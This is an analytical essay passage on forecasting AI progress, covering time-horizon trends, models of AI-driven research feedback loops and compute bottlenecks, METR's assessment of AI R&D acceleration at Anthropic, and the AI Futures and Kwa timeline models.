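The results also vary a lot within a single company, so even "software" is too broad a category to have one level of ability. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs but 25% when writing code for running models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

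### The running example in working time

If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach about 36,000 hours, or 18 working years, by the start of 2030. The capabilities index suggests a much shorter horizon. Naam cites a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points on the index. The projected score of 197 is about 24 points above Fable 5.2's, which would lengthen a 27-hour horizon to about 700 hours, or a little over four working months. The results differ so much mainly because the projection of 197 assumes that progress slows after 2027.

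If the twelvefold gap between METR's tasks and OpenAI's own work persisted, these horizons would correspond to about 60 and 3,000 hours of real research work at 50% success. An agent at the lower end could handle a week or two of work before someone had to check it, and one at the upper end could take on a project of a year and a half.

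## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

Agents that can do a week or more of research work would also speed up progress, because AI companies would use them to build better agents. The mathematician I. J. Good described this feedback loop in 1965, predicting that a machine more intelligent than any person would design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". The projections above extend past rates of progress, so they include whatever help AI gave researchers at the time but not any later increase in that help.

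How much the loop matters depends mainly on how much research effort better AI adds and how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

### The standard model

Economists use a simple formula for research in general, and forecasters apply it to AI software:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *R* is research effort and *k* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is lower if they often duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes once researchers have found the easy improvements. If β is 1, doubling *A* halves the growth rate that a given effort produces.

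While people do the research, companies have to keep adding staff and chips to maintain a steady pace of progress. In the long run, *A* then grows at *r* times the growth rate of *R*, where *r* = λ/β.

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that doubling the software's efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. Then *R* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes this test as whether the algorithms at least double in quality when research effort doubles and the number of chips stays the same.

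The table shows one case of each kind. In both, λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

| | *r* = 1.25 (β = 0.8) | *r* = 0.8 (β = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 29 months |
| All ten doublings | 2.9 years | 12.3 years |

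At a constant pace, ten doublings would take five years. When *r* is 1.25, the formula allows infinitely many further doublings in the year after the tenth, though real software would reach some limit first.

It would probably also run into delays that the formula leaves out. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't become infinite in finite time unless the time per loop shrinks quickly towards zero. It also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. In the example, every doubling after the sixth takes less than three months, while GPT-6 Astra's training run alone took at least 90 days. Progress could still be very fast if each new model brought a larger improvement than the last, but developers would need to find much quicker ways to put improvements into use.

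The loop still matters when *r* is below 1. Progress fades only when the supply of chips stops growing. If companies keep adding chips for AI researchers to run on, software eventually grows at *r*/(1 − *r*) times the growth rate of the chips. With *r* at 0.5, software grows as fast as the chip supply, and with *r* at 0.8 it grows four times as fast.

### Published estimates of *r*

If past growth has been steady, *r* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses 3x a year for both, which gives *r* = ln 3/ln 3 = 1, on the boundary.

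Neither figure is certain enough to show whether *r* is above or below 1. If research effort still triples each year, the other rates of algorithmic progress considered earlier (1.57x, 2.1x and 10x a year) give an *r* of 0.4, 0.7 and 2.1. Research effort is also hard to measure, because it combines staff, experiments and AI agents. Staff at the leading companies grew 2 to 3x a year. If total effort only doubled while efficiency tripled, *r* would be 1.6.

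Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a range for *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. 80,000 Hours also concludes that *r* could be below 1 but has a good chance of being above it. These estimates all rely on data from years when training runs and experiments were growing quickly. If some of the measured progress depended on that growth, *r* would be lower with a fixed number of chips.

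### Davidson's model of partial automation

The calculation with fixed chips starts when AI can do all the research. Tom Davidson's 2023 model covers the period before that. In the model, more spending, better chips and better software raise the effective compute of the largest training run. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of cognitive tasks, including some in software and chip research. Automating those tasks speeds up the research, which raises effective compute further. Automation also makes the economy grow faster, which pays for more chips.

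Davidson guessed that training AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, would take about four orders of magnitude less compute than the 1e36 FLOP needed for AI that can do all of them. If effective compute grew 15x a year, crossing that gap would take 3.4 years, or 1.7 years if automation doubled the average pace. Davidson's own median was about three years.

The running example's 2.6e29 FLOP run is equivalent to about 1.5e34 FLOP with 2020 methods. A straight line between Davidson's two marks would put that run at roughly 64% of cognitive tasks.

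The model is useful because it allows for years of partial automation before any sudden jump, but its two thresholds are guesses. GPT-6 Astra's 1e27 FLOP is equivalent to about 1.6e30 FLOP with 2020 methods, almost two orders of magnitude below the 20% threshold. Coding agents were already doing much of the work in AI research when that model was trained, so the threshold looks too high, at least for that field.

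### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even without any growth in staff or compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

*r* × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI ability from better algorithms) > 1

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. A regression across models suggests that a tenfold gain in effective compute adds about 15 points, or 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of effective compute. With *r* at 1, each extra index point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

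The actual figure seems to have been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is very likely too high, but even if it is right, the productivity gain was (ln 4)/16, or 9%, per point. They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger.

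That conclusion depends heavily on *r*. If *r* were 2.1, as it would be with software improving 10x a year, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already have passed it. The threshold also depends on how compute translates into index points, and would rise to 19% with the 12 points per order of magnitude used earlier for reasoning models. In a July 2026 note on the paper, METR researchers Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham call the calculation very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

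The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become very good at making training code more efficient, because a program can measure the result, without improving as quickly at work that is hard to score. Training efficiency would then accelerate while the ability to do most jobs did not. Forecasters should therefore be careful not to treat fast progress on research benchmarks as equally fast progress towards AI that can do all remote work.

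### The bottleneck objection

Most doubts about an intelligence explosion come from things that AI can't speed up by thinking faster. AI research needs experiments, and experiments need compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10%.

Suppose that experiments and researchers' work matter equally and neither can easily replace the other. In one common formula for this,

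research output = 1/(0.5/labour + 0.5/compute)

with both inputs starting at 1. Ten times as much labour then raises output only 1.8-fold, and unlimited labour only doubles it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggests a formula in which labour replaces compute more easily: labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In that case, ten times as much labour raises output 3.5-fold, and there is no ceiling.

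In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test which kind of formula is right. In their first model, labour can replace compute fairly easily. Their second model allows for experiments having to grow along with frontier AI models, and in it labour and compute have to increase together. Which result is right depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work at full scale, and this data isn't enough to determine that.

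Tasks that AI can't yet do cause a similar problem. If AI did 90% of research work 100 times as fast and people did the remaining 10% at the old speed, research as a whole would go only about nine times as fast, because the part done by people would take up more than 90% of the time.

Gains can also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a task that requires two computations, so the total compute is the sum of both. If the two need equal compute and AI reduces one to almost nothing, the total falls by about half and then stops falling until AI can improve the other.

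One reply to the objection is that better researchers need fewer experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic compared Claude's choices in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview's choices were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. An AI that picks promising experiments more often makes more progress with the same chips. Some improvements also need little compute to test, such as those that make a finished model cheaper to run.

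Better models also earn more revenue, which companies use to buy more compute for experiments. This loop is slower because data centres take years to build, and it could fail for any of the financial or physical reasons described earlier.

It is unclear whether better algorithms would help without larger training runs. The biggest past gains from algorithms grew with the size of the run, and Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme case in which progress stops once algorithms are ahead of the available training compute. They also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected runs to grow, and might have looked for different ones if compute had been fixed.

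I think the objection is a good reason to doubt that AI progress will become nearly instantaneous once research is automated, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will become two or three times faster. Even fairly strict formulas allow a speedup of that size, especially while companies are still adding chips.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the current speedup is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. The data covered benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents.

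The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. According to passages quoted by thezvi, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. METR's overall judgement is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

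Unreleased models noticeably affected the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic published earlier with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR's estimate includes newer models. Outsiders who see only released models would find the acceleration much harder to detect.

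METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, which makes the result more surprising. Suppose training compute grew 4x a year throughout, software had been improving 3x a year, and index scores rise in line with effective compute. For scores to rise 1.9 times as fast, software would have to improve about 28x a year, which is three times its old pace on a logarithmic scale. Even at METR's low figure of 1.3, software would have to improve 1.7 times as fast on the same scale. METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because of diminishing returns and because past progress had depended on compute.

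METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. Infobae reports METR's estimate as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. Staff told METR that AI helped mainly by assisting researchers, and that fully autonomous work played a smaller part but showed signs of growing. METR also says that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. This is compatible with nostalgebraist's suggestion that large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. If it did, part of the 1.9 is a one-time gain.

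The attribution to AI is difficult for outsiders to check. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say that they relied on redacted material. It acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too.

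The broadcaster KSL reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. This suggests that METR reached its own conclusions, but it doesn't replace the missing evidence.

METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration if it gave too little weight to causes other than AI, to the index's focus on tasks with checkable answers, or to the possibility that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may have underestimated the acceleration if some growth rates have risen again recently or if the index doesn't capture part of the models' practical value.

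METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it isn't confident in this finding. Even if there is no bottleneck for a year, one could still appear well before 2030.

The study is good evidence that progress at Anthropic sped up and moderate evidence that AI was the main reason. It covers a single company, and it doesn't show that the speedup will grow.

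### Work led by AI, and lines of code

Other measures describe AI's part in research more directly but are less closely tied to the speed of progress. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The rapid rise is more informative than the level. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models. If people no longer had to spend any time on that 26%, they could do 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as much work. The true effect could be smaller if they spend much of the saved time supervising, or larger if Claude also helps with the other 74%.

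Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Thomas Kwa of METR used a standard economic formula to calculate that the eightfold increase would multiply output per researcher by 8^0.5, or 2.8, if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else. The result barely changes if coding and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. The eightfold increase also makes it unlikely that other work strictly limits the amount of useful code, because then even infinitely fast coding could only have doubled that amount.

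This assumes that the new code is as useful as the old. If AI writes nearly twice as many lines for the same function, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. It would fall further if researchers now write many programs that they hardly need or that they write because coding with AI is fun. Kwa's central guess is 2.5. By Greenblatt's formula, with compute unchanged, 2.5 times the labour would raise overall progress about 1.7-fold, which is close to what the benchmarks show.

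### Staff surveys and controlled trials

Anthropic's staff give much higher estimates. In informal polls in October 2026, those using its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By the same formula, 12 times the labour would make overall progress about 3.9 times as fast, twice the measured acceleration. Either these estimates are too high or the extra output adds much less to research than people believe.

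METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's speed is not the same as the company's. In May 2026, METR similarly criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, broad questions and framing. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Surveys are better evidence that staff find each new model more useful than the last.

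METR's 2025 trial is the main reason to distrust self-reports of how much AI speeds up work. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reports these results.

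Random assignment makes this trial better evidence of cause and effect than any survey. But it covered a small group of programmers using early-2025 tools on code they already knew well, so it is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. It also measured time per task, not the pace of a whole research programme.

Repeating the trial has become difficult because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Kwa writes that this prevented METR from running another such experiment. METR has since tried a different design, described on 30 November 2026. Each participant uses AI to make a training script run faster, with the same task for everyone and a limit of eight hours of their own working time. METR randomly assigns them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. This design can measure how much a better model helps, which is close to the quantity that Cunningham and colleagues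 need. It can't measure the total benefit of AI, because nobody works without it.

### What the NanoGPT speedrun adds

The NanoGPT speedrun allows a direct comparison between people and agents, since both work on the same well-tested program. By April 2026, AI agents had shared credit with people for four of the contest's 77 records. METR judged all four improvements real but fairly shallow. One agent, Station, found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, an error that people had missed for months. The contest's results don't include failed attempts or the cost of the agents, so they don't measure the agents' efficiency.

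METR (2026) then measured cost directly, estimating that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of skilled work, or roughly $2,500. It also ran six long attempts with AI agents to calculate the "expenditure horizon", the budget above which a person achieves more than an agent for the same money, and found it was between $0 and $3,000. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when METR retested them, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most attempts, although METR thinks its setup was wasteful.

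Agents therefore did well on small budgets but ran out of ideas on larger ones. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that picks the low apples and leaves the high ones to people. In this model, adding a second agent does not double the gain, because it can reach only the same apples as the first.

More compute can take agents further. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) covers a related contest that counts training steps instead of time. It reports that agents cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930 in May, a 2% improvement that took about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours. By August the human record was 2,600 steps. In a new test that started from 3,290 steps, Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 after almost nine days, according to Prime Intellect. That closed 82% of the gap to the human record, compared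 with 39% for Opus 4.8.

These results show agents improving quickly at a kind of work that matters for training AI. But the contest is a poor guide to overall progress, because gains in such short runs may not carry over to frontier training. It also leaves out people and agents working together, which is how most AI research now happens.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that no single measure of this automation is enough and suggest combining several. They propose, among other things, that companies report how much of their research budget goes on computing and how much on people. Cunningham and colleagues also want to know how much goes on running AI agents. If companies spend sensibly, that share shows how much a given increase in agents' work would add to research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by coding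 agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but the effect on research also depends on how large the share is.

### The running example with faster research

The table shows how different speedups would change the running example. Software improves 3x a year until the end of 2026 in every row. Doubling its pace means two years of progress in one, or 9x a year, and tripling it means 27x. The last column converts the 2.6e29 FLOP training run at the start of 2030 into FLOP with 2020 methods, for comparison with Davidson's 1e36.

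| Software progress from 2027 | Total software gain since mid-2025 | The 2030 run with 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 140-fold | 1.5e34 FLOP |
| 9x in 2027, then 3x a year | 420-fold | 4.6e34 FLOP |
| 9x a year | 3,800-fold | 4.1e35 FLOP |
| 27x a year | 100,000-fold | 1.1e37 FLOP |

The last row shows roughly what would happen if the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic applied to the whole frontier and lasted until 2030. The run would then exceed Davidson's requirement by an order of magnitude. If only the pace of software progress doubled, the run would fall slightly short, but effective compute would be growing 36x a year, so a run in the spring of 2030 would be large enough.

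The second row is a short acceleration that ends when the easy gains run out, equivalent to only about five months of ordinary progress in effective compute. The forecast therefore depends more on how long the acceleration lasts than on how fast AI research is moving at the end of 2026. We can't estimate that duration from a year of one company's benchmark data.

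## Turning the estimates into probabilities over dates

Nobody knows how much effective compute human-level AI requires. A forecaster can still give dates by assigning probabilities to different requirements and projecting how fast the supply will grow:

P(arrival by date *t*) = P(requirement ≤ supply at date *t*)

The probability of arrival in a given year is then the number of orders of magnitude of compute that developers add that year, multiplied by the probability assigned to each of those orders of magnitude. A year can get a high probability because compute is growing fast, or because it is passing through amounts that the forecaster thinks might be enough.

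### A simple example

Suppose the requirement is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12 orders of magnitude above the mid-2025 frontier, a training run of 5e26 FLOP. The top of that range is close to Cotra's evolutionary estimate of 1e41 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is 11.7 orders above the frontier if algorithms improve 3x a year. By the same calculation, Davidson's 1e36 FLOP is 6.7 orders above it.

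Supply grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year until the start of 2030, combining 5x growth from training compute with 3x from algorithms. After that it grows by 0.5 orders a year, about what 1.5x from compute and 2.1x from algorithms would give. Each year before 2030 adds 10 percentage points to the chance of arrival, and each later year adds about 4. The last column repeats the calculation for a requirement of 0 to 20 orders.

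| Start of | Supply above mid-2025, in orders | Chance of arrival, 0 to 12 orders | Chance of arrival, 0 to 20 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 3.0 | 25% | 15% |
| 2030 | 5.4 | 45% | 27% |
| 2035 | 7.9 | 66% | 40% |
| 2040 | 10.4 | 87% | 52% |

These inputs are illustrative, so the results are not a forecast. No evidence shows that every order of magnitude is equally likely, and the upper limit is a choice. Raising that limit alone from 12 to 20 moves the median date from early 2031 to early 2039.

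The supply path matters less over this period. Runs of 1e29 to 2.6e29 FLOP, which looked easier to afford, would put supply 4.4 to 4.9 orders of magnitude above its mid-2025 level at the start of 2030. With the narrower range, that lowers the chance of arrival by then from 45% to 37–41%.

A forecaster also has to update as time passes. On this path, the supply of compute had grown by 1.7 orders of magnitude by December 2026, and no AI could yet do all remote work. A forecaster using that standard should rule out the first 1.7 orders of magnitude and spread their probability over the rest of the range. The chance of arrival by the start of 2030 is then 36% with the narrower range and 20% with the wider one. If there is a 10% chance that no amount of compute would be enough with current methods, as Cotra allowed in 2020, both figures fall by roughly a tenth of their value.

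### Whether it comes soon or much later

People often claim, based on the drop from 10 points a year to 4, that human-level AI will arrive either within a few years or much later. *Slowdown After 2028* makes a version of this argument, suggesting that if the models of about 2030 don't reach human level, it could take decades more.

The simple example supports only part of this. If human-level AI has not arrived by the start of 2030, the median date becomes 2036 with the narrower range and 2044 with the wider one. The narrower range's wait of six or seven years is hardly "much later". The example also shows no dip in probability in the early 2030s. Year for year, human-level AI is less likely to arrive then than in the late 2020s, but no less likely than in the late 2030s.

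Even this milder version depends on compute growth actually slowing. Limits on money and chips make a slowdown likely around 2030, though progress might not slow at the same time. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expects that if compute growth drops sharply by 2029, progress won't be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers take time to learn how to use much larger runs. The commenter also guesses, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff altogether, the pace of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. If supply in the example keeps growing by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year until the start of 2032, the chance of arrival by 2035 rises from 66% to 78% with the narrower range.

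The essay's longer wait also depends on a low limit to how much reinforcement learning can improve models. It cites an experiment in which models trained this way beat their base models when each had a few attempts at a problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. This suggests that the training mostly made models better at finding answers they could already produce. That worry was reasonable in 2025 but is much harder to hold after models produced proofs for famous open problems in 2026, although better pretraining also contributed to those results.

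The claim also requires that automated research does not make up for the lost compute. Suppose training compute grows only 1.5x a year after 2030, but software improves 9x a year instead of the usual 3x, which is twice the pace on a logarithmic scale. Effective compute then grows 13.5x a year, almost as fast as the 15x before the slowdown. So if the pace of software progress doubled and stayed there, it would cancel nearly all of the slowdown. METR's measurement at Anthropic implies that software there is already improving faster than that.

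The effect of automation might not last, because researchers need chips for experiments and a shortage of new chips would slow software progress too. But forecasting "soon or much later" means predicting that this effect will fade at about the time compute growth slows, and that prediction needs its own argument.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, derives the effective compute required from benchmark results instead of assuming a range. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates METR's time horizons to the task length that the forecaster guesses would indicate an Automated Coder, meaning AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The model then projects compute and staff, lets AI speed up the research as it improves, and repeats the simulation many times with different input values.

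After the Automated Coder milestone, the model tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. An AI that matches the best human researcher's taste is a Superhuman AI Researcher and makes human AI researchers obsolete. Later milestones are AI that at least equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence, which is far better than any person. The model converts research ability into general ability only very roughly, so its dates for automated coding are more trustworthy than its later dates.

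With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the December 2025 version gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. Lifland moved the median to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and data shortages, with a 10th percentile of mid-2027 and a 90th of 2085. So 40% of the probability falls in the five years before the median, or about 8 percentage points a year, and another 40% falls in the 52 years after it, or about 0.8 points a year. This forecast has the same "soon or much later" shape as the simple example, but with a much longer tail. Part of that tail comes from Lifland's judgement, because the model's own 90th percentile was 2062.

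Lifland also gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year, and 60% within three years. In the median simulation, better research taste alone does not sustain an intelligence explosion, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last.

The model usually assumes that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the one before. The Project argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, which implies an infinite horizon, and steady exponential growth never reaches one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the work with Lifland, found that steady growth would delay the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. If horizons doubled every four months, steady growth gave 2030. Kokotajlo leaned towards expecting this faster pace to fade,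 but it had not faded by November 2026.

Kokotajlo also said in advance that AI revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would favour earlier dates, and that growth of twofold or less would favour later ones. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew almost fourfold during the year.

About three months after publishing the model, the AI Futures Project reported shorter timelines, and Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder earlier than his previous estimate of late 2029. The Project published another update after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and presents this as a disagreement with the Project. This implies that the Project now puts the chance at 50% or more. A year earlier, Lifland gave only a 10% chance of an easier milestone by mid-2027.

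METR's finding explains some of the change in the forecast. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI research to speed up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, but METR measured a factor of about 2 at Anthropic. Because the forecast moved this far on one company's data, it could move back just as far if the acceleration fades.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects to the model's main input. The gap between benchmark horizons and performance on OpenAI's own research tasks is a good reason to require a longer benchmark horizon before calling a system an Automated Coder, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress.

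### Kwa's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and Thomas Kwa of METR worried that its dates depended too much on a few of them. Changing only how quickly horizon doublings get easier could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents Kwa's alternative, which has eight parameters and leaves out time horizons. Its two equations are

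growth of *S* per year = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(−β)

*f* = σ(*v* × ln(*CS*/*E*))

*S* is software efficiency, *C* is compute, *L* is human labour and *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of them, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The exponents α and ζ set how strongly labour and compute contribute to software progress, and β sets how quickly software gets harder to improve.

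The first equation is the standard research model with automation added. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when AI can do half, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and when it can do 99%, each gets 100 times as much. The second equation turns effective compute into automation. Better software and more chips raise effective compute, which automates more research and so improves the software further.

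| Input | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|
| Software progress at the start of 2026 | 5x a year |
| Share of research tasks AI could do then | 25% to 50% |
| Gain in effective compute to go from 50% to 73% of tasks | 4.5x to 67x |
| Difficulty exponent β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Labour's share of research inputs | 12% to 35% |
| Human labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute | Grows 2.6x a year until 2029, then 2x, slowing to 1.25x by 2058 |

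The median simulation reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032. By 2035, most simulations have 300 to 3,000 times the research output. Three of Kwa's assumptions are deliberately cautious: AI never automates all research, tasks can't substitute for one another, and ability does not accelerate by itself as compute grows.

The model is more like the simple example than it looks. Starting from 37.5% automation, the middle of Kwa's ranges, effective compute must rise 6.3 orders of magnitude to reach 99% under the second equation. If compute contributes 2.6x a year and software 5x, effective compute grows 1.1 orders of magnitude a year and closes the gap in 5.7 years, in late 2031. Slower compute growth and harder software problems lengthen that time, while automation shortens it. At the extremes of the ranges, the gap is 3 or 10.4 orders of magnitude.

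Kwa's dates therefore depend mostly on how automation responds to effective compute. A β of 0.9 moves the median only to 2034. Moving it past 2036 requires both a high β and slow automation, where raising the share of tasks automated from 50% to 73% takes more than about 37 times as much effective compute. Labour's share has little effect because labour and compute are both growing quickly.

This model is a counterexample to the claim about much later dates, because its compute growth slows after 2029 and AI still does 99% of the research soon afterwards. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will give superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. That is too confident for a model built in about 15 hours from educated guesses. The spread of its forecasts covers uncertainty about the eight parameters but not the chance that the equations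 are wrong, which is why Lifland's tail is so much longer. Kwa also could not usefully test the model on past data, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

Kwa later guessed that AI multiplies the output of Anthropic's researchers by 2.5, which corresponds to 60% automation. This puts automation about six months ahead of the model's path through the middle of the February ranges. The difference is small, and Anthropic may be ahead of other companies.

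The model's endpoint is also short of human-level AI, because an AI that does 99% of AI research might still be unable to do many ordinary remote jobs.

### Time horizons when compute slows

A slowdown in compute growth delays AI progress far more if algorithms improve only because companies keep adding compute for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes that assumption, which rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

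In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic progress depends on the compute used for experiments. If experiments and training runs grow at the same rate, then

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage gain in horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms, and λ/β is the *r* of the research model when compute is the only input. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If γ is constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

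Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use nearly the same methods. The logarithm of the horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude. They estimate γ at 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The line flattened slightly at the highest levels of compute, and they do not treat evidence from two families as decisive.

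They then replaced the past trend with OpenAI's own 2025 projection of its compute spending, which slows from about 2028. With this projection, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it arrives seven years later than on the old trend. Stricter milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If the flattening is real, the delays grow, and even a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

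Adding human researchers changes little. By a rough calculation, halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%.

In this model, horizons can't speed up for long unless training compute does. The events of 2026 fit that assumption badly, because METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. Whitfill and colleagues say the model holds only until software begins to drive its own progress, which may already be happening. The method still gives a useful pessimistic case from here on.

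For example, suppose horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months until the start of 2030, when growth in compute falls from 5x a year to 1.5x. Compute would then grow a quarter as fast on a logarithmic scale, so horizons would take about 14 months to double. AI would still reach a working-year horizon at 50% success in autumn 2028, before the slowdown. The slowdown would delay the same horizon at 99% success from autumn 2030 to autumn 2032.

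### Which assumptions move the dates most

| Change | Milestone | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement of 0 to 20 orders instead of 0 to 12 | Human-level AI in the simple example | 2031 to 2039 |
| Horizon doublings don't get easier | Automated Coder, with Kokotajlo's settings | 2029 to 2034 |
| OpenAI's projected compute instead of the past trend | One-month horizon at 50% success | 2029 to 2033 |
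| β of 0.9 | 99% automation in Kwa's model | 2032 to 2034 |

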